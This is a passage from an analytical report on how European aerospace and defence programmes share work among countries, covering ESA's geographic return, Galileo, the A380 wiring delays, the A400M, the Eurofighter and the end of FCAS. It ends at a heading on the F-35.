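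The EU hoped to have Galileo working in 2008. A plan for private companies to share the cost collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the funding. In a competition for the first 14 operational satellites, the German company OHB beat Astrium, a much larger manufacturer that had built test satellites for the system, and won the contract in 2010. OHB delivered its first satellites well behind schedule, and Galileo began its initial services in December 2016, eight years later than first planned.

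The finished Galileo system is very good, and ESA's *Space Benefits for Earth 2025* (2025) describes it as the most precise in the world, with more than five billion users. But it was later than Ariane 6, in large part because of its financing, and nobody knows what the same satellites would have cost under geographic return. The 2010 contest is evidence that open procurement can bring in a new supplier, but not that the whole programme was cheaper or faster.

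The EU's more recent experience with IRIS², its planned network of satellites for secure communications, is less encouraging. The network is due to enter service in stages between 2027 and 2030. ESPI says that the EU ended up relying on a single consortium, with very little competition and direct political pressure from governments, and that this led to significant delays and a higher price. ESPI was defending ESA's approach, so it had a reason to choose an unflattering example. Even so, IRIS² shows that governments can press for work for their own firms without a formal rule. Under geographic return, each government at least knows how much work it can expect.

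### What the economic studies measure

Both sides would benefit from better evidence on what countries gain from ESA. The research organisation RAND Europe and the polling company Ipsos carried out the most detailed recent study (Bryan and colleagues) for the UK Space Agency, which spends roughly 70–75% of its budget on ESA. The researchers reviewed documents and contract data, interviewed 102 people, counted scientific publications and asked outside experts to assess three programmes.

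They also used a statistical method called difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of ESA contracts on British companies. Suppose firms with ESA contracts grow from 100 employees to 120, while similar firms without them grow from 100 to 110. The method attributes 10 of the 20 extra jobs to the contracts, because the other 10 would probably have appeared anyway. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which may not be true if ESA's contracts tend to go to companies that were already about to expand.

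Bryan and colleagues estimate that each £1 of public money invested in ESA programmes brings £7.49 of direct benefit to the British economy. They report lasting increases in employment, productivity and private investment among firms that worked on ESA contracts. They also say that Britain could achieve very few of these benefits outside ESA, partly because ESA gives British firms access to European partners and a larger pool of money.

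Estimates of this kind depend heavily on what they include. An earlier evaluation, from 2022, found a return of 11.8 to 1 on Britain's investment in ESA. Most of that return came from spillovers, the benefits to firms and people outside the original contracts, and the evaluation gave no date by which they would appear. Bryan and colleagues point out that only about 2.5 of the 11.8 fell between 2020 and 2036.

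Even if £7.49 is exactly right, it compares spending money on ESA with not spending it, rather than ESA with and without geographic return. The study reports that Britain has reached near parity between what it pays and the contracts it wins, partly because the UK Space Agency worked to raise Britain's share. But it also finds that few British companies can build and test a complete mission, which limits the contracts Britain can take on. Guaranteeing a country work through geographic return cannot quickly give it a prime contractor.

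ESA's own figures have a more basic problem. Citing a study by the consultancy Oxford Economics, ESA estimates that the €16.9 billion governments pledged in 2022 will generate €22 billion of GDP and €6 billion of tax revenue, and support nearly 33,000 jobs a year. Estimates like these trace spending through the economy. One method ESA has published sorts the agency's spending into 14 sectors, matches them to the broader industries in an economic model, and uses output and wage statistics to estimate the value added.

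The result measures how much economic activity the spending supports, which can be high even for a wasteful project. ESA's figures imply about €1.30 of GDP for each euro spent. The satellite in the earlier example costs €100 million when contracts are awarded on merit and €120 million when the partners share out the work. At the same ratio, the cheaper satellite generates €130 million of GDP and the more expensive one €156 million. The work-share version looks better because it costs more, although both satellites do the same job. The figure also doesn't show what governments would have achieved by spending the €16.9 billion on something else.

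### Subscriptions in 2022 and 2025

ESA evidently has no difficulty raising money under geographic return. Governments pledged €16.9 billion at its 2022 ministerial meeting, 17% more than in 2019, and €22.3 billion in 2025, another 32% more in cash terms, or 17% after inflation. The promise of work may attract money, but it cannot explain the increases, because geographic return applied at all three meetings. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the wish to depend less on the United States are more likely reasons. ESA also presented a new programme on European resilience in 2025, and Di Pippo saw that year's record total as a sign that Europe wanted to give strategic weight to its ambitions in space.

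How governments divide their money among programmes is more informative than the total they pledge. Britain pledged 11.2% of all subscriptions in 2022, but its share of individual programmes varied widely. It covered about 60% of the budget of Vigil, a spacecraft that will warn of solar storms, and almost 90% of ENDURE, which develops nuclear heat and power systems for spacecraft. It put only €15 million into launchers, less than 1% of its total pledge. Funding for the European Launcher Challenge was even more lopsided, with nearly all of it coming from the companies' home states.

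This pattern fits the claim that governments pay for programmes in which their own firms will get the work. It could also reflect what each country wants from space. Britain, for example, has made forecasting solar storms a priority. The two explanations are hard to separate because governments often build up industries in the fields they care about. A government's preference for some programmes over others also does not show how much it would cut its total contribution if its firms were no longer guaranteed a share of the work.

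Governments sometimes pay for space programmes that have no geographic return, such as the EU's, which have a budget of €14.9 billion for 2021 to 2027, or about €2.1 billion a year. But a country whose firms lose a Galileo contract cannot respond by ending its payments, because governments settle the EU budget as a whole for seven years and what each pays does not depend on its interest in space. ESA's optional programmes have no such commitment, so merit-based procurement would be less risky there if members first agreed to fixed contributions.

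## How Airbus divided its airliners, and why the A380 was late

The Airbus partners had less need than ESA to track each country's share of contracts. A different mix of firms wins ESA's contracts each year, whereas each Airbus country's aircraft maker owned part of the consortium and built much the same sections of every model. This gave the partners a steady share of the work for three decades, but nobody could see what a whole aircraft cost. Airbus became a single company in 2001, just as it was starting its most difficult project, the double-deck A380, which reached customers about two years late.

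### Partners as owners and suppliers

*How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*, from the think tank American Compass, calculates that before Airbus, European manufacturers together built 13% of large passenger aircraft, half as many as the American company Douglas. No private investor was willing to finance a challenger to Boeing. According to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*, the French, British and West German governments agreed in 1967 to pay the entire development cost of a shared wide-body airliner, which became the A300. The British government left the project in 1969, but Hawker Siddeley, the British firm designing the wing, stayed as a contractor. Its successor, British Aerospace, became a full partner in 1979.

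The consortium, Airbus Industrie, was formed in 1970 as a *groupement d'intérêt économique* (GIE), a French legal form for firms that want to run one activity together while remaining separate companies. A GIE needs little capital. Its profits and losses pass to its members, who are also liable for its debts. By the 1990s the French and German partners each held 37.9% of Airbus, British Aerospace 20% and CASA of Spain 4.2%. A central staff in Toulouse sold the aircraft and supported the airline customers, while the partners did most of the design and manufacturing in their own factories.

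Each partner kept to its national speciality, such as wings in Britain, but countries sometimes divided the work on one part of the aircraft. On the A300, according to American Compass (2023), Germany shared the fuselage with France, and the Netherlands made the wings' moving parts. Later models mostly followed the same pattern, though Germany gained a final assembly line in Hamburg for some of the smaller jets.

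Each partner sold its sections to the GIE at a price it had negotiated with the other partners. The GIE sold the finished aircraft to an airline, and the partners shared whatever was left in proportion to their ownership. A partner could therefore make money both as a supplier and as an owner, and the two interests conflicted. If British Aerospace had persuaded the others to pay $1 million more for each pair of wings, it would have gained $1 million as a supplier and lost only $200,000 as a 20% owner, leaving it $800,000 better off at the other partners' expense. CASA, which owned 4.2%, would have kept $958,000 of every extra million it was paid.

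A partner that revealed its true costs would have given the others a reason to demand a lower price. The GIE knew what it paid for a wing but not what the wing cost to make, and each partner knew only its own costs. Nobody could add up the four sets of figures to find out whether an aircraft made money at a given price, or which factory most needed to improve. The system's one real advantage was that partners kept the savings from making their sections more cheaply, at least until the next negotiation.

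In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into a new company, the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS). The following year EADS and BAE Systems (formerly British Aerospace) put their Airbus factories and engineers into a single company, owned 80% by EADS and 20% by BAE. Airbus's managers could now, in principle, see all the costs, impose common methods and move work from one country to another.

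In practice, EADS's main shareholders kept a careful national balance. The company had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each role. According to Aviation Strategy's *Airbus* (2006), in October 2006 the company delayed appointing a French manager as Airbus's second-in-command until it could find a senior German to balance him.

### Launch aid

European governments have helped pay for new Airbus models through repayable launch aid, a development loan that the manufacturer repays through a royalty on each aircraft it sells. Suppose a government lends €1 billion and receives €4 million per aircraft. It recovers the loan, without interest, after 250 sales. If Airbus sells only 150, the government receives €600 million and loses the other €400 million, whereas a bank would still demand full repayment. If the aircraft sells well, royalties can continue after the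 loan is repaid, and the government makes a profit.

American Compass puts total launch aid at more than $22 billion by 2018. It points out that Airbus first made an operating profit in 1990, twenty years after it was founded, and needed sustained government help to survive until then. American Compass favours industrial policy, but few private lenders would have waited two decades for a profit.

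Launch aid also tied funding to the division of work, because each government mainly supported the sections its own industry would build. Moving a section to a better factory abroad could mean losing the loan for that section.

The United States challenged launch aid at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2004. The WTO found that governments had lent to Airbus on better terms than it could have got commercially, and that this had harmed Boeing. In a parallel case, it ruled against some American support for Boeing. Each side won the right to impose tariffs, and in 2021 they agreed to suspend the tariffs for five years.

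### Market record

Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. In 2006, the worst year of the A380 crisis, Airbus reported a record 434 deliveries, 52% of the world total for aircraft with more than 100 seats.

| Year | Airbus deliveries | Boeing deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 305 | 281 |
| 2006 | 434 | 398 |
| 2012 | 588 | 601 |
| 2018 | 800 | 806 |
| 2019 | 863 | 380 |
| 2024 | 766 | 348 |
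| 2025 | 793 | 600 |

Boeing led in deliveries again from 2012 to 2018. Airbus's large lead since then owes a good deal to Boeing's troubles, beginning with the grounding of the 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes. The company that delivers more aircraft does not always win more orders. Airbus won 790 orders in 2006 and Boeing won 1,044, according to Fox News' *Boeing rival EADS posts 1 billion quarterly loss*, and Boeing also won more orders in 2025. Even so, national firms that had struggled separately together became the equal of the world's largest aircraft maker while dividing their work by country.

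It is harder to say whether this repaid the public money. The economists Baldwin and Krugman simulated the contest between the A300 and Boeing's 767 in the 1980s. They found that airlines gained from lower prices and Boeing lost, while the net effect on Europe was uncertain. In a 1995 study of the whole Airbus range, Damien Neven and Paul Seabright expected Europe to earn a positive return, mainly because Airbus took profits from the American manufacturers. Buyers gained less than one might expect, because Airbus also weakened McDonnell Douglas, Boeing's other competitor.

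Like the British study of ESA, these studies compare a world with Airbus to one without it, so they do not measure the work-share premium. A European company that chose its factories on merit may not have been possible anyway, because each government that paid for the A300 had an aircraft industry to protect.

By 2005 Airbus looked so successful that many observers, particularly in France, wanted to apply its model to other industries (Seabright, 2005, *National and European Champions*). The first A380 delay came in June 2005.

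### How the A380's wiring went wrong

Airbus launched the A380 in December 2000, shortly before it became one company, and divided the work much as it had for earlier airliners. Saint-Nazaire in France made the nose and centre fuselage, Hamburg the forward and rear fuselage, Broughton in Wales the wings, and Spain the tail. Airbus assembled the sections in Toulouse, then flew each aircraft to Hamburg for cabin fitting and painting. The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* reports that Hamburg filled in part of the River Elbe to enlarge the factory there, and that French taxpayers paid to widen roads so that the wings could reach Toulouse.

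An A380 contains some 98,000 wires, 40,000 connectors and about 500 km of cable, compared with 300 km of cable in the older A340. Technicians install the wires in harnesses, bundles that a factory has already cut to length. If a designer moves a bracket or a water pipe, the harness may need a longer route and be too short to reach its connector. Many cables pass through fuselage sections from different countries, so the teams designing them needed exact, current information about each other's work.

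Engineers were supposed to use a digital mock-up, a shared 3D model of the aircraft, to check that everything fitted before anyone made the parts. By 2004, Airbus had installed about 1,800 workstations for this work at its sites. But the model was reliable only if each team entered good data.

Toulouse and Hamburg used different versions of the design program CATIA. Calleam's *Airbus*, a case study in a collection of failed projects, says that the French and British teams had moved to version 5 while the German and Spanish teams stayed on version 4. Version 5 was a complete rewrite, and the two versions reportedly used different calculations for how tightly a bundle of wires could bend. A wiring harness could therefore look right in one office but not fit a fuselage designed in the other.

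Version 4 could model parts in 3D, although the Seattle Times describes it as working only in two dimensions. The newspaper also reports that Tom Williams, then head of production at Airbus, said the German engineers had entered their work into the mock-up in ways that distorted the results. In its October 2006 announcement, reprinted in domain-b's *Airbus confirms further A380 delay and launches company restructuring plan* (2006), Airbus said the root cause was that engineers had started using the 3D mock-up late and were still learning it. Incompatible software was therefore part of the problem, but giving all the engineers the same version without training them would not have prevented all of it.

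Airbus's chief executive, Noël Forgeard, had asked engineers in every country to use a single system, but those in Germany resisted. Calleam says that the A380's programme manager tried to standardise in 2001, but national pride and personal rivalries stood in his way. Under pressure to keep the project moving, nobody settled the matter. These accounts date from after the failure, when people had reason to blame each other, but EADS's own investigation also found that tools and processes differed between Airbus sites.

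Other errors had little to do with which version the engineers used. To save weight, Airbus used a lot of aluminium wire, and the mock-up did not properly allow for how aluminium behaves in bends. In AIN's *Airbus gets to grips with wire woes* (2006), Williams described laying cable from the front of the aircraft to the back and finding it half a metre too short. Engineers also found brackets that did not fit and walls where the computer showed open space.

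Andreas Fehring, the manager in charge of fixing the problem, described what happened next to Kingsley-Jones, a Flight International journalist who visited the assembly line in the summer of 2006. Many harnesses needed changes after ground and flight tests. A test might show, for example, that a power cable ran too close to a signal cable and had to move. Airlines also kept revising their cabins, which typically had around 500 seats, each with its own screen. Airbus had asked customers to settle their specifications very early to protect the production schedule, but some had not thought their choices through and changed them later.

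Airbus was already building aircraft for customers while these changes came in. A change that took 100 hours per aircraft had to be made on three test aircraft and ten other assembled airframes, for a total of 1,300 hours. Technicians often had to replace a whole harness, because each extra joint in a wire adds electrical resistance.

The factories made the problem worse by sending unfinished sections to Toulouse. Airbus feared that holding them back would create a bottleneck, so sections left on deadline even if their wiring was incomplete. Workers in Toulouse then had to do work that should have been done in Hamburg or Saint-Nazaire, in cramped spaces and often behind equipment already in place. The aircraft spent several months at an assembly station where Airbus eventually wanted them to spend two weeks. By the end of 2006, more than 1,000 engineers from Hamburg were in Toulouse helping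 with the repair.

### Three delays in sixteen months

Airbus had known about the bottleneck in harness design since spring 2005. That June it told customers to expect delays of up to six months. On 13 June 2006 it announced a second delay, of up to seven months. EADS's *Revised Airbus A380 delivery schedule* (2006) said there would be one delivery that year and probably no more than nine in 2007. EADS's shares lost more than 30% of their value the next day. Forgeard and the A380's programme head, the other leading target of EADS's critics, soon lost their jobs.

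DW's *Airbus A380 Delayed Again* (2006) reports that EADS warned in September of more delays but could not yet say how long they would be. The third delay, announced on 3 October, pushed deliveries back by another year on average. The three delays total about two years. In EADS's *Financial Statements and Corporate Governance* (2007), its finance chief, Hans Peter Ring, also said that the profit and cash from full production would arrive two years late.

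The table compares Airbus's planned and actual deliveries. The earlier targets come from EADS, FlightGlobal and China Daily's *EADS says A380 jet to be delayed a year* (2006). The original plan for 2007 was 20 aircraft according to FlightGlobal and 25 according to China Daily.

| A380 deliveries | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan before June 2006 | 20–25 | 35 | 45 | – |
| Plan of June 2006 | 9 | 26–30 | 40 | – |
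| Plan of October 2006 | 1 | 13 | 25 | 45 |
| Actual | 1 | 12 | 10 | 18 |

Singapore Airlines received the first A380 in October 2007, as scheduled in the last plan. But rewiring the early aircraft by hand took longer than Airbus expected, and after 2008 the financial crisis made some airlines less eager to take new ones. Airbus never built 45 A380s in a year.

Accounts of the crisis usually say that it cost EADS €4.8 billion in profit and €6.3 billion in cash. The first figure is the shortfall in operating profit from 2006 to 2010 against the original plan, and it overstates the permanent loss. In its October statement, quoted in DW's *Overruns Force Re-Think*, EADS attributed a €2.8 billion reduction to cost overruns and late-delivery payments that it could not recover. FlightGlobal explains that EADS expected to earn the other €2 billion or so after 2010. The Birmingham Post's *More delays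 increased costs feared* instead adds the €2.8 billion to earlier losses. In June, EADS had forecast profit shortfalls of about €500 million a year for four years, which also makes €2 billion, so both readings reach the same total. FlightGlobal's reading fits better with EADS's description of the €2.8 billion as irrecoverable.

The exact cash figure is less certain. A trade report reposted by NYCAviation quotes Ring as telling analysts that the shortfall up to 2010 would be "slightly more than €6 billion", which is consistent with €6.3 billion. The cash shortfall was larger than the lost profit because Airbus had to pay for parts and workers for aircraft it could not yet deliver, and airlines pay most of the price on delivery. Airbus received much of the missing cash later.

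In March 2007 Louis Gallois, then head of Airbus, put the cost of the delays at more than €5 billion for 2006 to 2010. Mail & Guardian reports that EADS had charged €2.5 billion of this to its 2006 accounts. EADS's *Annual Review 2006* (2007) shows that Airbus went from an operating profit of €2.3 billion in 2005 to a loss of €572 million in 2006, although the A350, the A400M military transport and a weak dollar also contributed to the fall.

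### Weak sales

The A380 failed commercially because most airlines preferred smaller aircraft with two engines, which were cheaper to run and easier to fill. The delay did not cause the failure, since an A380 delivered on time would have had the same four engines and the same number of seats. In 2006 Airbus still believed that the world would need 1,500 aircraft with more than 450 seats, and it hoped to sell half of them. It delivered 251 A380s before it stopped production in 2021, 123 of them to one airline, Emirates.

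Airbus lost some orders because of the delay. FedEx cancelled ten freighters and ordered from Boeing instead, UPS later cancelled ten more, and Airbus never built the freighter version. The delay also raised the number of aircraft Airbus had to sell to recover its development costs. According to Aviation Strategy, EADS told investors in October 2006 that the figure had risen from 250 to 420. Airbus's final sales would have just met the earlier target if the aircraft had sold at the prices Airbus had assumed at the time.

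### Work-share, management and schedule

National work-share contributed most directly to the different design tools. Hamburg and Toulouse had belonged to separate companies with their own engineers and methods, and the old consortium had little power to change how they worked. Workers on the two sides also distrusted each other. A French union leader told The Seattle Times that the Germans had hidden the problem to save German jobs, though his members stood to benefit if job cuts fell on Germany. Christian Streiff, who ran Airbus for about three months in 2006, denied that Hamburg's electrical engineers were to blame and said that managers of several nationalities had failed.

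Work-share may also have placed difficult work in the wrong factory. Aviation Strategy argues that governments' launch aid led Airbus to assign a wide-body's fuselage assembly to Hamburg, a site new to such complex work. Combining a new site, workforce, product and technology is risky. Airbus might have chosen Hamburg for other reasons, but having to give each sponsor a substantial part of the work made it harder to choose another site.

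However, the same factories had shared the work on earlier Airbus models without a comparable delay. They were also producing other aircraft at a record rate while the A380 was half-finished, and EADS (2007) attributes its revenue growth that year to record deliveries. Splitting the work between countries was therefore not enough by itself to cause the delay.

EADS's investigation offers a better explanation. It found that Airbus had not adequately replaced its old system, in which four national companies each had clear responsibilities. Under the GIE, a partner sold a section to the others and had to answer for it. After 2001 everyone worked for the same company, but the engineers still used different methods, and nobody controlled what passed between them as closely as before. Work-share had left Airbus with separate teams, and the unfinished merger weakened the arrangements that had held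 them accountable.

The schedule and the variety of cabins would have caused trouble in a single-country company too. Airbus chose to increase production while still developing the aircraft, let airlines order very different cabins, and sent unfinished sections to final assembly. Boeing had a production crisis in 1997 and 1998, when a new parts-tracking system left half-finished aircraft around its Seattle hangars. Aviation Strategy says Boeing dismissed the head of its airliner business within four months and soon had the problem under control. Airbus took more than a year after the first signs of the A380's wiring trouble to produce an honest schedule. Aviation Strategy blames French and German managers' reluctance to report bad news to their superiors, but this generalises about national character from little evidence. A fight for control of EADS in the summer of 2006 also distracted the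 company's leaders.

### Power8 and the A350

Airbus put the same proven design tools at all its sites and formed multinational teams to use them. It could not wait for the new tools before delivering any aircraft. Streiff considered stopping the A380 line, but the sales chief, John Leahy, warned that restarting might take two years and that many orders would be gone by then. Workers therefore wired the first two dozen or so aircraft largely by hand, while engineers redesigned the harnesses for later ones.

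The wider restructuring programme, Power8, aimed to save about €2 billion a year from 2010, raise productivity by 20% and cut aircraft development time by two years. Analysts had doubts about the programme. FlightGlobal reports that an earlier cost-cutting plan was expected to save €1.2 billion instead of its €1.5 billion target, and Goldman Sachs thought Airbus would need to dispose of seven of its 16 European sites.

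Work-share soon became an issue again, this time over who should lose work. Germany's economics minister demanded that France and Germany share job cuts and closures fairly. In February 2007 Airbus announced a plan to cut 10,000 jobs over four years, with 4,300 in France, 3,700 in Germany, 1,600 in Britain and 400 in Spain. It sold a factory in southern Germany and part of its Filton site in England, but found no acceptable buyers for several other French and German plants. Airbus turned these plants into subsidiaries and later took them back fully into its own manufacturing business.

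Tim Clark, the president of Emirates, claimed that Airbus could build aircraft 20–30% more cheaply if it reorganised, and he wanted it to reconsider Hamburg's role. His figure is the nearest thing to an estimate of how much work-sharing added to Airbus's costs. But Emirates was the A380's largest customer, so Clark had reason to press for lower costs, and his figure covered a complete re-engineering of the company, including changes unrelated to nationality. Williams accepted that the simplest industrial solution might not be possible because any solution also had to work politically, and the A380 kept travelling between Hamburg and Toulouse.

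EADS approved Airbus's next large airliner, the A350, in December 2006. EADS's *A350 XWB launch* (2006) says the board assumed Airbus would carry out Power8 in full. Airbus kept most of the national specialities. Broughton assembles the wings, Hamburg builds fuselage sections, Saint-Nazaire prepares the nose and forward fuselage, and Spain makes the horizontal tail. Final assembly is again in Toulouse, but the aircraft no longer goes to Hamburg to have its cabin fitted. Airbus gave about half of the structural work to outside partners, including an American firm that makes part of the fuselage.

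The teams and the main suppliers shared one digital mock-up and used common software. Airbus gave airlines a catalogue of cabin options it had already designed, which limited one-off wiring changes. It also tried to have sections properly equipped before they reached Toulouse.

The A350 was still late: Airbus had planned to deliver the first one in 2013 but delivered it in December 2014, partly because of a problem with the machines that drilled its wings. Production then rose much faster than it had for the A380. Airbus delivered 14, 49 and 78 A350s in the first three full years, compared with 12, 10 and 18 A380s. The A350 is smaller and had many more orders, so its sales alone would have justified faster production. But Airbus had spread the work over at least as many countries as before, and wiring problems did not stop production again.

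## Work-share in joint military aircraft

Governments that develop a military aircraft together are also its customers. Unlike airlines buying an Airbus, each usually expects a share of the work in proportion to the number of aircraft it orders. A government can therefore win more work by ordering more aircraft than it needs. If it later cuts the order, the partners have to divide the work again.

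### The A400M contract

The A400M is a four-engined propeller transport that can carry a light armoured vehicle and land on a rough airstrip. In May 2003 Germany, France, Spain, Britain, Turkey, Belgium and Luxembourg ordered 180 of them for about €20 billion from Airbus Military, a company mostly owned by Airbus. They placed the order through OCCAR, an agency that manages joint weapons programmes for European governments.

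*Conditions financières et industrielles de mise en œuvre du programme A400 M* (2009), by the French senators Masseret and Gautier, describes the A400M as the first programme of its size to follow a "commercial approach". A single fixed-price contract covered development and production, much as if an airline were buying the aircraft. Airbus could choose its suppliers, and the governments promised not to interfere. Both sides wanted this after bad experiences with earlier programmes, including the Eurofighter.

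The governments also tried to weaken the link between orders and work. In 1997 they agreed that Airbus should choose suppliers on quality and price, and consider each country's orders only where this did not harm the programme. But the final contract included a work-allocation clause that Masseret and Gautier consider very close to juste retour. The ownership of Airbus Military also partly followed the orders. Turkey's aircraft maker held 5.56%, matching Turkey's 10 aircraft out of 180, and a Belgian company held 4.44%, matching the eight ordered by Belgium and Luxembourg.

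In June 1997 eight governments planned to buy 291 aircraft. Italy and Portugal left, Britain cut its order from 45 to 25, and Germany cut its order from 75 to 60. The senators report that 75 aircraft was thought to be more than the German forces needed. The negotiations took six years longer than planned, and by the end the governments were in a hurry to sign.

### A new engine from a new consortium

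No Western turboprop was powerful enough for the A400M, so any supplier would have had to develop a new one. Airbus's managers at first preferred an offer from Pratt & Whitney Canada, but politicians wanted a European engine. In *Question écrite n° 18356*, the French deputy Abelin urged the prime minister to look at the matter because the North American bid seemed likely to win on short-term economic grounds. Airbus chose Europrop International (EPI), a consortium of Rolls-Royce, Snecma of France, MTU of Germany and ITP of Spain. The aircraft's four largest customers would all get work on its engine as a result.

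People still disagree about who made this decision. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Tom Enders reconnaît des erreurs énormes dans la conduite du programme A400M* (2016) quotes Enders, then Airbus's chief executive, as saying that European heads of government persuaded the company to use an inexperienced consortium while Airbus carried the responsibility. A French defence minister told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that Airbus had been free to choose and had preferred EPI.

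Masseret and Gautier's account is closer to Enders's. They found that Airbus had asked the governments to buy and supply the engine themselves, which would have moved the risk to the governments. The governments refused because they wanted a single company to be responsible for everything. But the senators think Airbus should have demanded more time or money in return for accepting a European engine, and they could not establish whether it had.

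### Causes of the A400M's delay

Airbus was due to deliver the first aircraft in October 2009. France received it in August 2013, almost four years late.

The engine delayed the first flight. Its control software had about 275,000 instructions, compared with 90,000 for the A380's, because it also controlled the propeller. The engine ran well on the ground, but civil certification requires a full record of how engineers developed the software, and EPI could not provide one in time. MTU had written the software and Snecma had supplied the main control computer. For the first few years, none of the four partners had authority over the others. Masseret and Gautier doubt that a purely industrial decision would have given the engine to four companies without a leader.

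The engine caused more trouble after the aircraft entered service. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *L'A400M continue d'inquiéter l'armée* (2016) reports that a gearbox problem forced the French air force to inspect engines after 60 flying hours and then every 20 hours, an interval barely long enough for a return trip to a theatre of operations. The gearbox came from Avio, an Italian company owned by the American firm General Electric. Italy had left the programme, so Avio cannot have been chosen to reward Italian orders.

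The A400M would probably have been late even with a perfect engine. Two essential navigation systems were behind schedule, and the empty aircraft weighed 12 tonnes more than planned. Airbus's parent company, EADS, considered two further navigation functions technically impossible at the time. The schedule allowed six and a half years from the start of development to the first delivery, although according to EADS military transports usually take 10 to 15. Masseret and Gautier illustrate the risk by calculating that if the airframe, engine and electronics each had an 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all three would be ready was about 50% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

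The governments had agreed early on a common aircraft with few national options, so changing requirements explain little of this. But some requirements were too ambitious, and the contract made them hard to change. In most weapons programmes the customer and the manufacturer keep adjusting the specification, price and schedule as problems appear, but the A400M's commercial contract did not allow this. OCCAR could not even decide whether the engine needed a propeller brake without asking the governments. An EADS witness later told the Assemblée nationale that joint programmes work much better when the contracting agency has full powers and an established company leads the work.

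The fixed price also encouraged both sides to underestimate the risk, and each made a mistake that had little to do with work-share. Airbus Military says the governments refused to pay for a $500 million programme to test the new technology first. Airbus treated the A400M as little different from an airliner, and its managers gave most of their attention to the A380.

### The rescue in 2010

By early 2009 EADS had set aside almost €1.8 billion for losses on the A400M. Britain was threatening to leave, and Germany was refusing to renegotiate. In March 2010 the seven governments agreed in principle to pay €2 billion (10%) more and take 170 aircraft instead of 180. They also provided €1.5 billion that Airbus would repay from export sales. EADS told the Assemblée nationale that the smaller order would raise its own costs, because it had to recover the development cost from fewer aircraft.

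If the governments paid the original €20 billion plus the €2 billion, the price of each aircraft rose from about €111 million to €129 million, or 16%. Airbus covered much of the remaining overrun. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation, Airbus took a €1.3 billion charge on the programme in 2017 and another €436 million in 2018, when it was renegotiating the contract again. The fixed price therefore protected the governments from part of the cost but did not make the aircraft cheaper to build. France's audit office, the Cour des comptes, concluded in *La coopération européenne en matière d'armement* (2018) that the A400M had no equivalent in the world but fell short of the capabilities its customers expected.

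### The Eurofighter's four assembly lines

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain each make parts for every Eurofighter Typhoon. Germany builds the centre fuselage, for instance, while Italy makes the left wing and Spain the right. But each country also has a final assembly line for its own air force's aircraft, at Warton in Britain, Manching in Germany, Turin in Italy and Getafe in Spain. This keeps assembly jobs at home and gives each country engineers who know the whole aircraft.

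The British National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001) allows a rough estimate of what the extra lines cost. The Office's consultants found that the unit cost of defence equipment falls by up to 10% each time output doubles. One line building 620 aircraft makes four times as many as each of four equal lines. That is two doublings, so its unit cost could be as low as 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of theirs. Four complete production lines would make each aircraft up to 23% more expensive. The Eurofighter partners duplicated only final assembly. If that accounts for a tenth of the aircraft's price, the penalty is up to about 2%.

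Order cuts caused more difficulty. The partners first planned to buy 765 aircraft and had reduced this to 620 by 1998.

| | First planned order | Share of total | Order in 1998 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 250 | 33% | 232 | 37.4% |
| Germany | 250 | 33% | 180 | 29.0% |
| Italy | 165 | 22% | 121 | 19.5% |
| Spain | 100 | 13% | 87 | 14.0% |

Britain reduced its order but gained a larger share of the work, because the other countries cut theirs by more on average. Germany had wanted to go down to 140 aircraft, which would have left it with about 24% of the total. After long negotiations, it agreed to buy 40 more than that and kept more of the work. Britain's share of the work on the Tornado, an earlier joint fighter-bomber, had also risen, from 42.5% to 47.7%, when Germany ordered 98 fewer aircraft.

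A partner that cuts its order can also endanger the whole programme. In 1993 Germany reduced its planned order for COBRA, a radar that locates enemy artillery, from 28 to 5. The National Audit Office reports that this cancelled the manufacturer's maximum price and raised the unit cost by 25%, which none of the partners could afford. Finding savings and getting new national approvals took 42 months. A merit-based programme would also have lost economies of scale, but it would not have had to move work between countries.

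### The end of the joint FCAS fighter

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. They wanted a new fighter to replace the French Rafale and the Eurofighter by about 2040, together with drones and a "combat cloud", a network linking the aircraft. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie* gives an estimated cost of €80–100 billion.

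According to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*, the companies agreed in 2019 that Dassault, the maker of the Rafale, would lead the fighter and Airbus the drones and the cloud. After Spain joined, Airbus represented two of the three countries. If the three countries split the fighter work equally, Airbus would do twice as much of it as Dassault, even though Dassault would be leading it.

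Dassault wanted its leadership to include choosing suppliers. Its chief executive, Éric Trappier, proposed new rules to make this clear and accused Airbus of wanting an unwieldy partnership like the Eurofighter's, according to HotNews.ro's *Avionul de vânătoare european de generația a cincea este „mort* (March 2026). Airbus wanted to keep the existing rules. Both positions were reasonable, since Dassault did not want to be responsible for an aircraft it could not control, and a prime contractor free to choose suppliers could have taken work away from Germany and Spain after they had agreed to pay.

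The companies also argued over patents and revenue, and their governments wanted different aircraft. France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and operate from an aircraft carrier, and Germany did not, so an agreement on work-share might not have saved the project. Dassault had less reason to compromise than a small ESA member because it had already built a fighter without foreign partners.

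On 6 June 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz recommended to President Emmanuel Macron that they give up the joint fighter, and the news became public two days later. The French Dispatch's *The Death of FCAS* says that the partners had committed about €3.4 billion without building a demonstrator that could fly, and accuses Germany and Airbus of preparing the break in advance. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blames the companies, but also said in November that the project had started with too much ideology and too little attention to organisation and contracts.

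The joint work on the combat cloud continues, and France is developing its own fighter. Germany plans to decide by the end of March 2027 whether to join GCAP, the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, or support a new European project led by Airbus. Libertad Digital's *Alemania decidirá en marzo de 2027 a muy tardar qué hace con* (2026) reports that German officials favour a new project, possibly with Sweden, because the GCAP partners have already divided the work and German industry would do badly as a late entrant. The new aircraft would arrive several years after GCAP's, which is due around 2035. Spain is waiting for Germany's decision. In mid-November, Linnemann's *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (2026) still described Germany's choice as open.

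### Best value on the F-35

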